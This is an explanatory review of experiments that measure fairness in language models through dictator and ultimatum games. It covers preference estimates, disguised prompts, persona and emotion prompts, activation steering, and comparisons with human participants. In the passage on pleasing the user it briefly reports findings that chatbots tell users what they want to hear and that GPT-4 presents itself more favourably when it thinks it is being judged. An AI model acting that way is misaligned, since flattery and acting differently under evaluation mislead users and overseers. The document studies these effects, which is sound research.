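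The offers in the table come from the paper's regressions, for prompts that did not ask for a rationale. The paper uses α for aversion to having more than the other player and β for aversion to having less, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt, and reports the estimates as logarithms. The last two columns give them as ordinary numbers in Fehr and Schmidt's notation.

| Model | First-person offer (%) | Player A offer (%) | Adviser offer (%) | β (having more) | α (having less) |
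|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4 | 44.5 | 1.1 | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 43.6 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 15.9 | 43.7 | 0.8 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29.2 | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 50.9 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
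| Phi 4 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 52.3 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36.1 | 44.3 | 29.8 | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.2 | 46.6 | 34.5 | 2.02 | 1.86 |

Some offers fell sharply in the adviser version, but its prompt also included a reminder that Player A wanted "the highest possible number of points". Llama 4 Scout's drop from about 45 per cent to 1 per cent may show only that it followed this instruction. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended about half, even though this left Player A with only half the points. If they failed to work out the best offer when told to maximise Player A's points, their even splits in the other versions are weaker evidence of a concern for fairness.

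Gemma 3 has no estimates because it always offered nothing, which any β below 1/2 explains equally well if there is no noise. Because the table omits Gemma 3, it overstates how averse to inequality the full set of models was.

### How far to trust the estimates

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate, except Llama 4 Maverick, disliked inequality notably more than people do. The direction of this finding is better supported than its size. The sign of 2β − 1 doesn't depend on the noise, so gifts that cluster around half point to a β above 1/2. But under the likelihood printed in the paper, as described above, different combinations of α, β and λ fit equally well. The β estimates of 3.68 for OLMo 2 and 1.48 for Phi 4 therefore don't show that OLMo 2 dislikes being ahead more than twice as much as Phi 4 does. The paper also cites its small estimates of λ as evidence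 that the formula explains the choices well, but the data can't determine λ either.

Eight of the nine estimates of β are above 1, the value at which Fehr and Schmidt thought preferences became very implausible. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the models would rather both players get nothing than keep $100 while the other player gets nothing. A dictator game never offers that choice, but a researcher could easily test for this preference with a question like the one Schmidt and colleagues put to GPT-3.5.

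The estimates of α are even more indirect, since nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject a low offer. In the formula, a dictator never wants to give more than half, whatever his α, so any larger gift must be noise. The estimates therefore depend on how rarely the models gave more than half. Responses to ultimatum offers would be much better evidence of how a model reacts to getting less.

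The fit also depends on the wording. Put into the formula, Mistral Small 3.1's estimates imply an average gift of about 43 per cent, which is close to its offer as Player A but far above the 15.9 per cent it offered in the first-person version. Offers changed again when the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade.

The formula does not match the distribution of Maverick's offers. The paper reports that the Llama 4 models tended to alternate between offering almost nothing and offering almost half. With Maverick's estimated parameters and offers in steps of 10 per cent, the formula predicts that about 64 per cent of offers would fall between 10 and 40 per cent. With one fixed set of parameters, its distribution has a single peak, so it can't reproduce two separate clusters. Splitting the answers by prompt, or estimating a mixture of a selfish type and an equal-splitting type, would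 describe them better.

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by saying that offers of 40 to 50 per cent "are commonly accepted". That would be relevant in an ultimatum game, but in this game Player A gains from a rejection. The estimation assumes that Player A expects every offer to be accepted. If a model offered more to avoid a rejection and losing the pot, the formula would count this as dislike of inequality.

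Cook and colleagues appear to have mixed up the human values they use for comparison. Citing Nunnari and Pozzi, they give values equivalent to 0.42 for having more and 0.49 for having less, but Nunnari and Pozzi's averages are 0.29 and 0.43. The 0.42 therefore seems to be the human value for having less, placed under the wrong heading because the paper had swapped the letters. The 0.49 matches neither average. A larger revision from December 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, used 289 estimates from 40 articles and raised the averages to 0.33 for having more and 0.47 for having less.

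Correcting the values doesn't reverse the paper's conclusion, because the estimates for the eight models other than Maverick are higher than any of these human figures. The average human β is below 1/2, the point at which the formula predicts an even split, so a person with β = 0.29 would give nothing. Most real dictators give something, however. β varies from person to person, and the average describes few people. Nunnari and Pozzi note that Fehr and Schmidt's original paper assumed a β of 0.6 for 40 per cent of people and 0.25 or less for the rest. With those values, 40 per cent of dictators would give half and the others nothing, for an average gift of 20 per cent.

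### Changing the price of giving

Researchers can narrow down β by offering the dictator several budgets with different multipliers, which change the price of giving. With a multiplier of m, the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given, so the gap between their payoffs narrows by 1 + m dollars. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator gives until the payoffs are equal if β is above 1/(1 + m), and gives nothing if β is below it.

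| Multiplier | Dictator equalises payoffs if β is above |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 1 (ordinary game) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

A dictator who equalises payoffs when gifts quadruple but gives nothing when they double has a β between 0.2 and 0.33. The ordinary game would show only that his β was below 0.5. Changing the multiplier also helps separate β from noise, because it changes the value of giving by a known amount while λ stays the same.

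Some budgets test the Fehr–Schmidt formula itself. In an experiment described in *Direct Tests*, both players start with $10, and every dollar the dictator gives up brings the other player $3. A selfish dictator gives nothing, and so does a Fehr–Schmidt dictator, because a gift costs him money and puts him behind. A dictator who gives anyway may care about the other player's payoff or the players' total payoff, but he isn't acting on inequality aversion as the formula defines it.

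With enough budgets, a researcher can also test whether any stable set of preferences could explain the choices, without assuming a formula. Suppose a dictator has $100 and the experimenter doubles gifts. He keeps $90 and gives $10, so the payoffs are $90 and $20. He could have kept $50 and given $25, which would have left each player with $50 and $25 of the budget unspent.

He then gets $150, and the experimenter halves gifts. This time, he keeps $50 and gives $100, so both players end up with $50. He could have repeated the earlier payoffs of $90 and $20 by keeping $90 and giving $40, with $20 left over. When he chose $90 and $20 earlier, he could also have left both players with $50 and had money left over. If more money for either player is always an improvement, no fixed ranking of payoffs can explain both choices.

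Economists also measure how serious such contradictions are. In this example, the payoffs the dictator turned down would have cost 75 per cent of the first budget and 87 per cent of the second. The contradiction disappears if the researcher ignores alternatives that cost 87 per cent or more of a budget, so the dictator's consistency score is 0.87, where 1 means no contradictions.

The stake has to vary along with the multiplier for this test to be demanding. If the dictator always has $100, a higher multiplier just adds better options. A model can then contradict itself only by giving something at a low multiplier and nothing at a higher one, so it could choose quite erratically and still pass.

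Chen and colleagues applied this approach to GPT in 2023, with budgets for risk, time, social preferences and consumption. According to Cook and colleagues, the choices were highly consistent and sometimes scored higher than people's. This result is now mainly of historical interest. Very different motives can also produce high consistency. A model that always keeps everything gets a perfect score, and so does one that halves every budget out of habit, since halving also maximises the product of the payoffs.

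## Testing whether the preference is stable

A model that gives half in every run may prefer fair splits, may have learned that people approve of even splits, or may be reproducing the experiment's usual result from its training data. A formula fitted to its gifts gives the same parameters in all three cases. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the task or the model and check whether the split changes.

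### Three reasons to give half

A model with a general disposition towards fairness would split money evenly whenever two parties have equal claims to it, whatever the game is called and even in situations nobody has written about.

In an ordinary dictator game, a trained habit of giving approved answers would look much the same as a stable preference for generosity. The people whose ratings shape a chatbot's training may prefer generous answers to greedy ones. Cook and colleagues suspect that models have such a habit and cite evidence from outside economics. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone was judging its answers. Sharma and colleagues found that five chatbots tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A model with this habit should be most generous when the question sounds like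 a test of character, or when the user gets the money.

A model might also recognise the game and repeat an answer from its training data. That answer could be to give nothing, as theory predicts for a selfish player, or just as easily to give half, since many people in experiments give a good deal. Neither answer should persist reliably once the model no longer recognises the game.

| Change to the task | Disposition towards fairness | Habit of approved answers | Recall of the experiment |
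|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the game but keep the claims equal | Still splits evenly | Gives less if the task no longer sounds moral | Split may move either way |
| Make the user the recipient | No change | Gives more | No change |
| Use an unfamiliar game | Still aims for a fair result | Gives whatever sounds fair | Has no standard answer to repeat |

Tests that tell a model to be selfish show how much pressure it takes to change how the model splits the money. They don't distinguish between the three explanations for its default split, because a model that follows instructions will give less whatever the reason for that default.

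### Disguising the game

Cook and colleagues rewrote their dictator game as everyday transactions with the same payoffs, a technique called masking. In one prompt, the user is back from Japan with yen that an exchange service would buy at full value. An acquaintance also wants the yen, and the user asks what discount to offer. A 30 per cent discount costs the user the same as a 30 per cent gift costs a dictator, and if the acquaintance refuses, the user can still sell the yen to the service at full value. Other prompts describe a landlord who can cut a tenant's rent and a currency trader who can sell to an institution at a discount.

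The table compares the discounts with offers in the undisguised game. The exchange and rent prompts each had two versions. The figures come from the paper's regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale. They don't account for the size of the pot.

| Model | Undisguised game, first person (%) | Currency exchange, two versions (%) | Rent cut, two versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 13.1 and 12.4 |
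| OLMo 2 13B | 50.9 | 38.5 and 15.3 | 21.6 and 5.9 |
| Phi 4 | 53.9 | 53.1 and 37.0 | 16.0 and 6.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36.1 | 16.3 and 30.8 | 22.5 and 23.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.2 | 12.6 and 23.7 | 25.8 and 27.7 |

OLMo 2's offer fell in every disguised version of the game, by 12 to 45 points. Phi 4's fell by 38 and 48 points in the rent versions but by less than one point in the first exchange version. The two Llama 4 models, which are not in the table, cut their offers to zero when the game was presented as a currency exchange or a trading problem.

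The researchers conclude that masking pushes models towards self-interest. Gemma 3 is an exception. It offered nothing in the game but suggested a rent cut of 12 or 13 per cent, so its selfishness was no more stable than the other models' fairness. The wording of the disguise also mattered a lot. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 dropped by 23 and 16 points between the two exchange versions, while the two reasoning models rose by 14 and 11.

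These shifts rule out a habit of always giving half, but not a disposition towards fairness. In the original game a pot "must be divided" and neither player has earned it, whereas the traveller already owns the yen. A fair-minded person could give away half of a windfall and still sell her own currency at full value. A better disguise would keep the windfall. For example, a shop's prize draw might give one customer $100 and let her name an amount for the stranger behind her in the queue.

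Some of the discounts are also hard to read as generosity. Phi 4's average discount of 53 per cent means advising the user to sell $100 worth of yen for about $47. It seems more likely that the model misread the transaction or defaulted to a familiar number. OLMo 2's discount in the same version dropped from 38.5 to 17.4 per cent when the prompt asked for a rationale, although the same request barely changed its offers in the undisguised game.

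Cook and colleagues designed the disguises to increase social distance, because people tend to give less to those they feel unconnected to. One of their exchange prompts tested this directly by replacing the acquaintance with "my best friend". No model's discount changed by more than 2.1 points, and the model that changed most gave the friend the smaller discount. The disguises probably changed something other than how close the models took the other person to be.

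Gui and Toubia, whom the paper cites, would tell the model what the researchers are varying, because hiding this can introduce inconsistencies. Disguising the experiment carries a similar risk. A model asked about a rent cut may assume a going rate for rent cuts that isn't in the prompt, so its answer would reflect that assumption as well as its concern for the tenant.

### Signs that the model knows the game

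The rationales contain some direct evidence of recall. Phi 4 cited "insights in game theory" when it appealed to offers that people commonly accept. Gemma 3 explained its zero offers as "rational self-interest" and added, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing."

Neither remark fits the game Cook and colleagues set, in which a refusal cost Player A nothing. Both models seem to have answered as if it were the ultimatum game. Phi 4 gave roughly the answer that people give in experiments, and Gemma 3 gave roughly the one that is optimal in theory. The apparent moral difference between a model that gives half and one that gives nothing may come from their drawing on different parts of the same literature.

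After reading the reasoning behind the disguised answers, the researchers think that masking works partly because it leads models away from this literature. But they give examples rather than counts, and they don't try to separate knowledge from preference. One could easily count how often each model names a game or cites an experiment, then compare the splits in answers with and without such a reference. A model that doesn't mention the game may still have recognised it, since its explanation need not include everything that shaped the answer.

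### Pleasing the user

In the first-person prompt of the same study, the model chooses how much "to offer to me", so the recipient is the user. In the Player A prompt, the recipient is Player B. If models split evenly to please the user, they should offer more in the first-person prompt.

Only two of the ten models clearly fit this prediction. Llama 4 Maverick offered the user 18 points more than it offered Player B, and Phi 4 offered 9 points more. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 offered the user 28 and 22 points less. The two Phi 4 reasoning models also offered the user less, by 8 and 12 points, and the remaining four models hardly changed their offers.

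Pleasing the user is therefore a poor general explanation. This test does not rule out a broader habit of sounding fair, because a generous offer to Player B also sounds fair. The prompts also differ in how easily a model can recognise the game. The Player A prompt describes two players who "are playing a bargaining game", which may have led the Mistral models to draw on how people usually play it.

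A more direct test would compare one model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Cook and colleagues attribute socially desirable answers to this training, and Araujo and Uhlig attribute the altruistic mode they report to it, but neither study makes the comparison. Chan and colleagues came closest. They found that larger versions of GPT-3 tended more towards equal splits, but only among versions with instruction training. These models are long out of date, and a trend across model sizes is not the same as a change within one model.

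Someone could run the test now, because AllenAI publishes copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. A model without assistant training continues a text instead of following instructions, so the game would have to be written as a passage for it to complete. If equal splits appeared only after the assistant training, that would support the explanation that models choose them out of a habit of giving approved answers. If equal splits were already common before it, the models more likely learned them from human writing.

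### Giving the model a character

Researchers can also ask a model to answer as somebody else. Cook and colleagues had models play 60 fictional people from a dataset that NVIDIA published in 2025. Each description gives facts such as age, education, job and home town, and a short character sketch. Most models gave 25,000 answers each. The choice of person explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 per cent for any of the other six models in the comparison.

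For those six, the character changed the reasons given more than the amounts offered. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45 per cent and explained, "As an experienced accountant, I value fairness and balance in my decisions." Gemma 3 offered nothing without a character and a positive amount with one, though often still less than other models.

This may not show a stable preference in the other six models. Someone's age and job are poor predictors of how she would divide a windfall, so a model could play her faithfully and still stay near its default. Descriptions of a person's morals have much larger effects. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for instance, the single word "selfish" cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gift from 46.4 to 22.1 per cent.

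*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) tested this more systematically with the Dark Factor of Personality. Psychologists use the term for the tendency, shared by traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, to put one's own gain first at other people's expense. The researchers wrote descriptions of five levels, from someone who puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain (level 1) to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy the suffering of others (level 5). Seventeen open-weight models then played the ultimatum game with €40, in which the proposer could offer only an even split or a division of €32 to €8.

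Averaged across the models, the rate of even splits fell from 91 per cent at level 1 to 77 at level 2, 42 at level 3 and 17 at level 5. For comparison with humans, a study by Hilbig and Thielmann had 4,166 people play the same game and answer a personality questionnaire. Among proposers, the rate of even splits was 90 per cent in the least selfish group and 34 per cent in the most selfish.

Ferraz and colleagues calculate that the models' decline was 34 per cent steeper and call the models oversensitive to personality prompts. "Oversensitive" is probably too strong. The human groups were based on questionnaire scores, and few people even in the top group may resemble a character who enjoys others' suffering. A model playing that character ought to be more selfish than the average person in that group.

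The overall averages, 53 per cent even splits for models and 81 per cent for people, aren't comparable either. Each model played every selfishness level equally often, but most human participants must have scored low on selfishness, because the human average is so close to the least selfish group's.

All 17 models became less fair as the description became more selfish, but they varied widely. Llama 3.2, Dolphin 3 and a small DeepSeek model still chose the even split more than half the time at level 5, while Google's smallest Gemma 3 model chose it in only 2 per cent of all its runs. Since the responder could refuse, a ruthless proposer might also pick the even split out of caution, so these rates understate how selfish the characters were meant to be.

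As responders, the models accepted €8 in 69 per cent of runs at level 1, 92 per cent at level 3 and 75 per cent at level 5. The level 5 description contains both greed and spite. Greed alone would lead a responder to take the money every time, but spite might lead it to refuse in order to hurt the proposer. Ferraz and colleagues report that people behaved differently, but their paper describes selfish people as more willing to accept the low offer in some passages and less willing in others, so the comparison for responders is unusable as it stands.

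### Making the model sad

Inducing sadness is a subtler intervention than inducing selfishness, because it doesn't tell the model how much to give. Tak and colleagues based their test of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on earlier studies in which sad people divided money more fairly. They ran the model in its reasoning mode and induced emotions either by telling it to act as if it felt them or by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The model gave reliably more in the dictator game under induced sadness. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it rejected unfair offers more often under induced sadness or disgust, which also matches findings on people.

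The model's reasoning text suggests that, when a prompt sets the emotion, the result comes from role-play rather than from something like a mood. In one example, a prompt told the model to be angry, and the model then had to choose between $20 and $30. It first noted that the user wanted it to pretend to be angry, then tried to work out what an angry person would choose. A model that reasons this way about sadness may give more because its training data included claims that sad people do, or because it infers that the user expects it to.

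Changing the activations avoids this problem because the model isn't instructed to perform an emotion. The change also affected the tone of the model's reasoning. In examples from other tasks, the model wrote that it was shaking or panicking. Across all the decisions, the researchers found that prompts had strong and often exaggerated effects, while changing the activations had smaller, less reliable effects that looked more like human behaviour.

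### Changing activations directly

Steering means altering a model's activations to shift its answers. Cook and colleagues built a control vector from pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". They recorded the activations for both prompts in each pair and used the difference as the vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations during a new task should make the model more self-interested, and subtracting it should make the model fairer.

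All the pairs came from the currency-trading disguise, but the vector also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Adding it moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 would move towards equal offers, though only at extreme strengths. The paper graphs these shifts without giving averages, so they are hard to compare with the effects of masking.

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at what such a vector contains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, which often match recognisable ideas. Across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this produced roughly 8.4 million features, which they narrowed down in several steps.

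1. They ran the dictator game with a "generous" and a "selfish" decision maker and recorded the difference in activations, δ, at each layer.
2. They scored every feature by how far δ pointed in that feature's direction, d. The score is the dot product δ · d.
3. They repeated this for eight other pairs of prompts with different stakes and synonyms. They kept only features that scored highly for all nine pairs and always pointed the same way.
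4. They ranked the survivors by average score and took the top 2,048.

They then ran the model on six sets of questions unrelated to the game. Three required quick judgements, such as whether a film review was positive, and three required several steps of reasoning, such as school arithmetic. Of the 2,048 features, 327 were relatively more active on quick judgements and 328 on reasoning.

To test whether the features affected giving, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but replaced some features' values with those recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Replacing the 328 reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts (49.1 and 22.1 per cent). Replacing the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by 0.6.

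The researchers suggest that the model's fairness may depend more on deliberate processing than on automatic responses. That fits poorly with Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning made models give less. A simpler possibility is that features active in arithmetic matter in the dictator game because the model has to produce a number there too.

### Carrying the effect to other games

Zhang and colleagues next combined the 655 classified features into a steering vector, f, and added it to the activations, h, under a neutral prompt. The steered activations are h + c × f, where c sets the strength and a negative c steers towards selfishness. They applied the same vector without further adjustment to dictator games with multiplied gifts, the ultimatum game, a public goods game and a trust game.

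Positive steering raised the amounts in all of the games and negative steering lowered them. The effect was large in the trust game, where an investor with $100 decides how much to send to another player, the experimenter triples that amount, and the other player may return some. As the investor, the model sent 16.4 per cent without steering, 43.2 per cent with positive steering and 2.8 per cent with negative steering.

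If the model had only memorised a separate answer for each famous game, a vector built from one game shouldn't shift its answers in the others so consistently. The transfer is therefore some evidence that these answers share an internal basis. It is weaker evidence that this basis is a concern for fairness, because in all of these games the kinder or fairer answer was a larger number.

The way the researchers labelled their features adds to this doubt. They labelled a feature self-interested if it made words such as "zero", "low" or "small" more likely, and fair if it did the same for words such as "half", "50" or "40". A feature that merely raised or lowered a numerical answer could receive either label.

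The steering that made the model give more as a dictator also made it demand more as a responder before accepting an ultimatum offer. A generous responder might well settle for less. The higher demand could reflect a concern for fairness, but it could also reflect a general shift towards larger numbers.

To rule out such a nudge, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three puzzles and found hardly any change. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1. But a puzzle has a definite answer, which may stay the same under steering that would change an open choice. A better check would be to steer the model while it divides $100 with nobody else involved. They did steer it in a task of this kind, where it split money between a safe and a risky asset, but they treated that as a test of related preferences, not as a check on the numbers.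 The study also used only one small model.

### Whether a shifting answer is a preference

Cook and colleagues argue that language models have structured tendencies, which researchers can estimate from choices as economists estimate people's preferences. Nobody in this dispute needs to claim that models have desires, and Cook and colleagues say they don't want anything. As evidence for structured tendencies, they point out that offers in the dictator game hardly depended on the size of the pot, a standard formula fitted most of them, and changes in context moved them in consistent directions.

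The opposing view is that the answers depend too much on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argue this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, their 2025 paper on tests of cultural alignment. Cook and colleagues cite it among work questioning whether models have stable preferences that prompts can reliably steer. They also cite Ross, Kim and Lo, who found that models' economic choices shifted with framing and irrelevant starting numbers in ways that stable preferences wouldn't produce.

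Steady offers across pot sizes don't establish a stable preference, because a model that writes "half" out of habit would be just as steady. The masking results only partly support the claim that offers shift in consistent directions. Both exchange versions lowered every offer that had been above zero, but the rent versions raised Gemma 3's. Switching from one exchange wording to the other lowered some models' offers and raised others'.

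A second experiment in the same paper further weakens the case for stable preferences. Models played an unemployed worker who receives a wage offer each day and must either accept it permanently or wait for a better one. The researchers used the lowest wage a model accepted to estimate its patience on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.8 means that a dollar tomorrow is worth 80 cents today. The averages ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, and estimates for the same model and prompt typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 as the economic details changed.

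Many models had immediately recognised the job-search problem as a textbook one, so the researchers disguised it as the sale of a financial asset. The job-search wording gave an estimate 0.46 higher than the disguised version for Mistral Small 3.1, but 0.38 lower for Phi 4. Cook and colleagues accept that preferences become less coherent, and harder to steer, as tasks grow more complex.

People also give different amounts when the setting changes, so sensitivity to context alone can't disqualify a model's preference. A better test is whether the answer responds to morally relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones. The models do badly on this test. Replacing an acquaintance with a best friend made almost no difference to the discounts, although most people would see a reason to treat a friend better. In Einwiller and colleagues' study, Gemini gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC"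 instead of "Bitcoin". These were different models in different experiments, so one study should try both kinds of change on the same model.

The reasoning texts that Tak and colleagues published include an example of a model's choice not matching its stated preference. With no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

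## Comparing models with human participants

Researchers usually judge whether a model's split is generous or selfish by comparing it with what people would give, so the verdict depends on which people they choose. They can use an average over a hundred published experiments, a group that read one unusual set of instructions, or individuals who answered the same questions as the model.

### What people offer and accept

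Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred experiments published over 25 years. Dictators gave about 28 per cent of the stake on average, but about a third gave nothing and about a fifth gave half.

The experiments behind that average also assign roles differently, which could affect the results. In some, half the participants are dictators and the rest only receive. In others, everyone decides as a dictator and the experimenter then carries out only half of the decisions. Engel's analysis did not separate the two. He also found that letting dictators take money had no significant effect on their behaviour. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that the economists Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his results in 2014 and confirmed most of them, but found that the option to take has a substantial effect. The 28 per cent average is therefore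 a poor benchmark for a taking game such as the Perm group's.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later set of meta-analyses of the ultimatum and dictator games, most proposers in the ultimatum game offer half, and most responders reject offers of 20 per cent or less. If just over half of proposers offer an even split, the others must offer just under 30 per cent on average for the overall mean to be 40.

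Responders were less willing to accept an offer when they had to state in advance which offers they would take. Asking a model for its minimum acceptable offer is much the same method, so researchers should compare its answer with those of people who also decided in advance. Inexperienced proposers offered more than experienced ones. A model doesn't clearly belong to either group, because it starts each run with no memory of playing but may have been trained on a great deal of text about the game.

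Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders behaved differently in different regions of the world, while proposers did not. Fieldwork outside industrial societies has found larger differences. Henrich (2000) ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose offers averaged only about 26 per cent. He argued that if the result held up elsewhere, economists would have to reconsider the assumption that all humans make economic decisions in the same way. Later studies of small-scale societies found further variation, which correlated with how people dealt with each other in everyday life. An offer of 40 per cent from a model is therefore typical of published experiments but well above the Machiguenga average.

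### Matching the average but not the people

A model that gives 28 per cent in every run of the dictator game matches the human average, but it doesn't behave like a group of people, some of whom give nothing and some of whom give half.

Suppose that 34 of 100 people give nothing, 40 give 30 per cent, 20 give half and 6 give everything. These invented figures roughly follow the human pattern, and the average gift is 28 per cent. A model could match this average without following the same pattern, for example by always giving 28 per cent, or by giving half in 56 of 100 runs and nothing in the other 44.

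A researcher can compare each model with the people by sorting the 100 human gifts and the 100 model gifts from smallest to largest, pairing them off in order, and averaging the absolute differences. The result, called the Wasserstein distance, is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

| Giver | Average gift (%) | Giving nothing (%) | Giving half (%) | Distance from people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
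| People (invented) | 28 | 34 | 20 | 0 |
| Model that always gives 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Model that gives half or nothing | 28 | 44 | 56 | 12 |

Neither model is a good stand-in for the group, but the erratic one is closer.

Some models always offer the same share. Polachek and colleagues collected 1,500 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to one version of the ultimatum game, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and it offered 30 per cent every time.

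This uniformity is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to replace human participants, but it matters less for a moral assessment, which treats the model as one agent. One person may also give the same share every time, so a researcher can rank the model among individuals. In the invented group, a constant gift of 28 per cent is larger than 34 people's gifts and smaller than the other 66. A small change in the gift can change the rank a lot, since a gift of 31 per cent would be larger than 74 of the 100.

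### Ten models in a rupee experiment

Polachek and colleagues took their human comparison from *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011). That experiment recruited 916 people in poor villages in Northeast India, where the researchers could afford to offer very large stakes. These ranged from 20 rupees, worth 1.6 hours of work, to 20,000 rupees, worth 1,600 hours.

Andersen and colleagues wanted to know whether people would still reject unfair offers when a rejection cost them a lot of money. Earlier experiments had produced too few low offers to answer this. In one, only five of 178 offers were below 10 per cent of the stake. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that encouraged low offers by explaining that a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum.

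The instructions lowered offers as intended. The 458 proposers offered 19 per cent on average, about half the usual figure. The average offer fell from 24 per cent of the smallest stake to 12 per cent of the largest, and rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. Earlier experiments that each compared different stakes, between $5 and $100, had generally found that stake size had little effect on offers or rejections.

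Polachek and colleagues gave ten models almost the same instructions, along with a version for the dictator game. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees and told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. They asked for 150 answers to each combination of game, stake and wealth, or 3,000 per model. They collected another 1,500 answers after adding the sentence "Respond as if you are human" to an ultimatum prompt.

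The table shows average shares for the four stakes that the villagers also faced. The last two columns estimate how much the ultimatum offer changed when the prompt mentioned 493 rupees of wealth or included the extra sentence. These estimates come from regressions that also include the fifth stake.

| Giver | Dictator giving (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) | Effect of wealth (points) | Effect of extra sentence (points) |
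|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 19 | +1.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 45 | −4.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 38 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 28 | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 20 | −3.7 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | −1.4 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 37 | −1.3 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 34 | −9.1 | +5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 23 | −14.9 | +15.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37 | 6 | −14.8 | +30.3 |
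| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 2 | +1.0 | +3.4 |

The paper's list of version identifiers has GPT-5 in the row for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the row for Opus 4.1, so it isn't clear which versions of these two models answered.

The five models below the human row, from GPT-5.1 to DeepSeek-R1, offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at 200,000 rupees. (The paper's summary table labels this comparison backwards, but the text and the detailed averages agree.) The researchers conclude that the other five models don't grasp the strategic side of the ultimatum game.

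That conclusion may be too harsh, because the two prompts differ in more than the veto. The ultimatum prompt includes a long argument that the responder should accept anything, while the dictator prompt has only a brief reminder that giving less leaves more for the giver. A model that accepted the longer argument could offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules. This might explain why GPT-4 gave 49 per cent as a dictator but offered only 23 per cent as a proposer. Sonnet 4.5's results don't fit a simple misunderstanding either. At a stake of 2,000 rupees, it gave 20 per cent as a dictator and offered 40 per cent as a proposer. One would expect a strategic player to offer more when the responder has a veto, but Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse at the other stakes.

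### Stakes, wealth and acting human

The share villagers offered falls by about 4.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the stake. The estimated fall is no more than about 2.3 points for any model, and for some models even that trend is misleading. Opus 4.1, for example, offered 23 per cent of 20 rupees, then 37, 8, 14 and 13 per cent as the stakes rose. A line through those figures slopes downwards, but the value of money doesn't explain the jumps between them.

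Polachek and colleagues suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which offered a smaller share each time the stake rose, can take the value of the stake into account. The amounts in rupees make this less convincing. The model's offers averaged about 1.2 rupees at the smallest stake and about 20 at the 20,000-rupee stake, where people offered around 2,400. It seems to have stayed close to the minimum that the instructions recommended.

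A detail about wealth can have a different meaning in a prompt than in a village. Some of the villagers had earned money in an earlier task, 493 rupees on average, which made no significant difference to their offers. The models were only given a sentence about such earnings near the start of the prompt, and nine of the ten then offered less. People might also take such a sentence as a hint that their wealth should affect their answer. In two reasoning texts that the researchers published, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the 493 rupees while considering a low offer in one and a more generous offer in the other.

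The prompt began by asking the model to act human, and repeating this request just before the answer had the largest effects. It raised Kimi K1.5's offer by about 30 points and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by about 7. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to wording rather than an ability to take account of how people behave. GPT-4o's results support this view, because it already offered 34 per cent, well above the villagers' 19, and the reminder raised its offer further.

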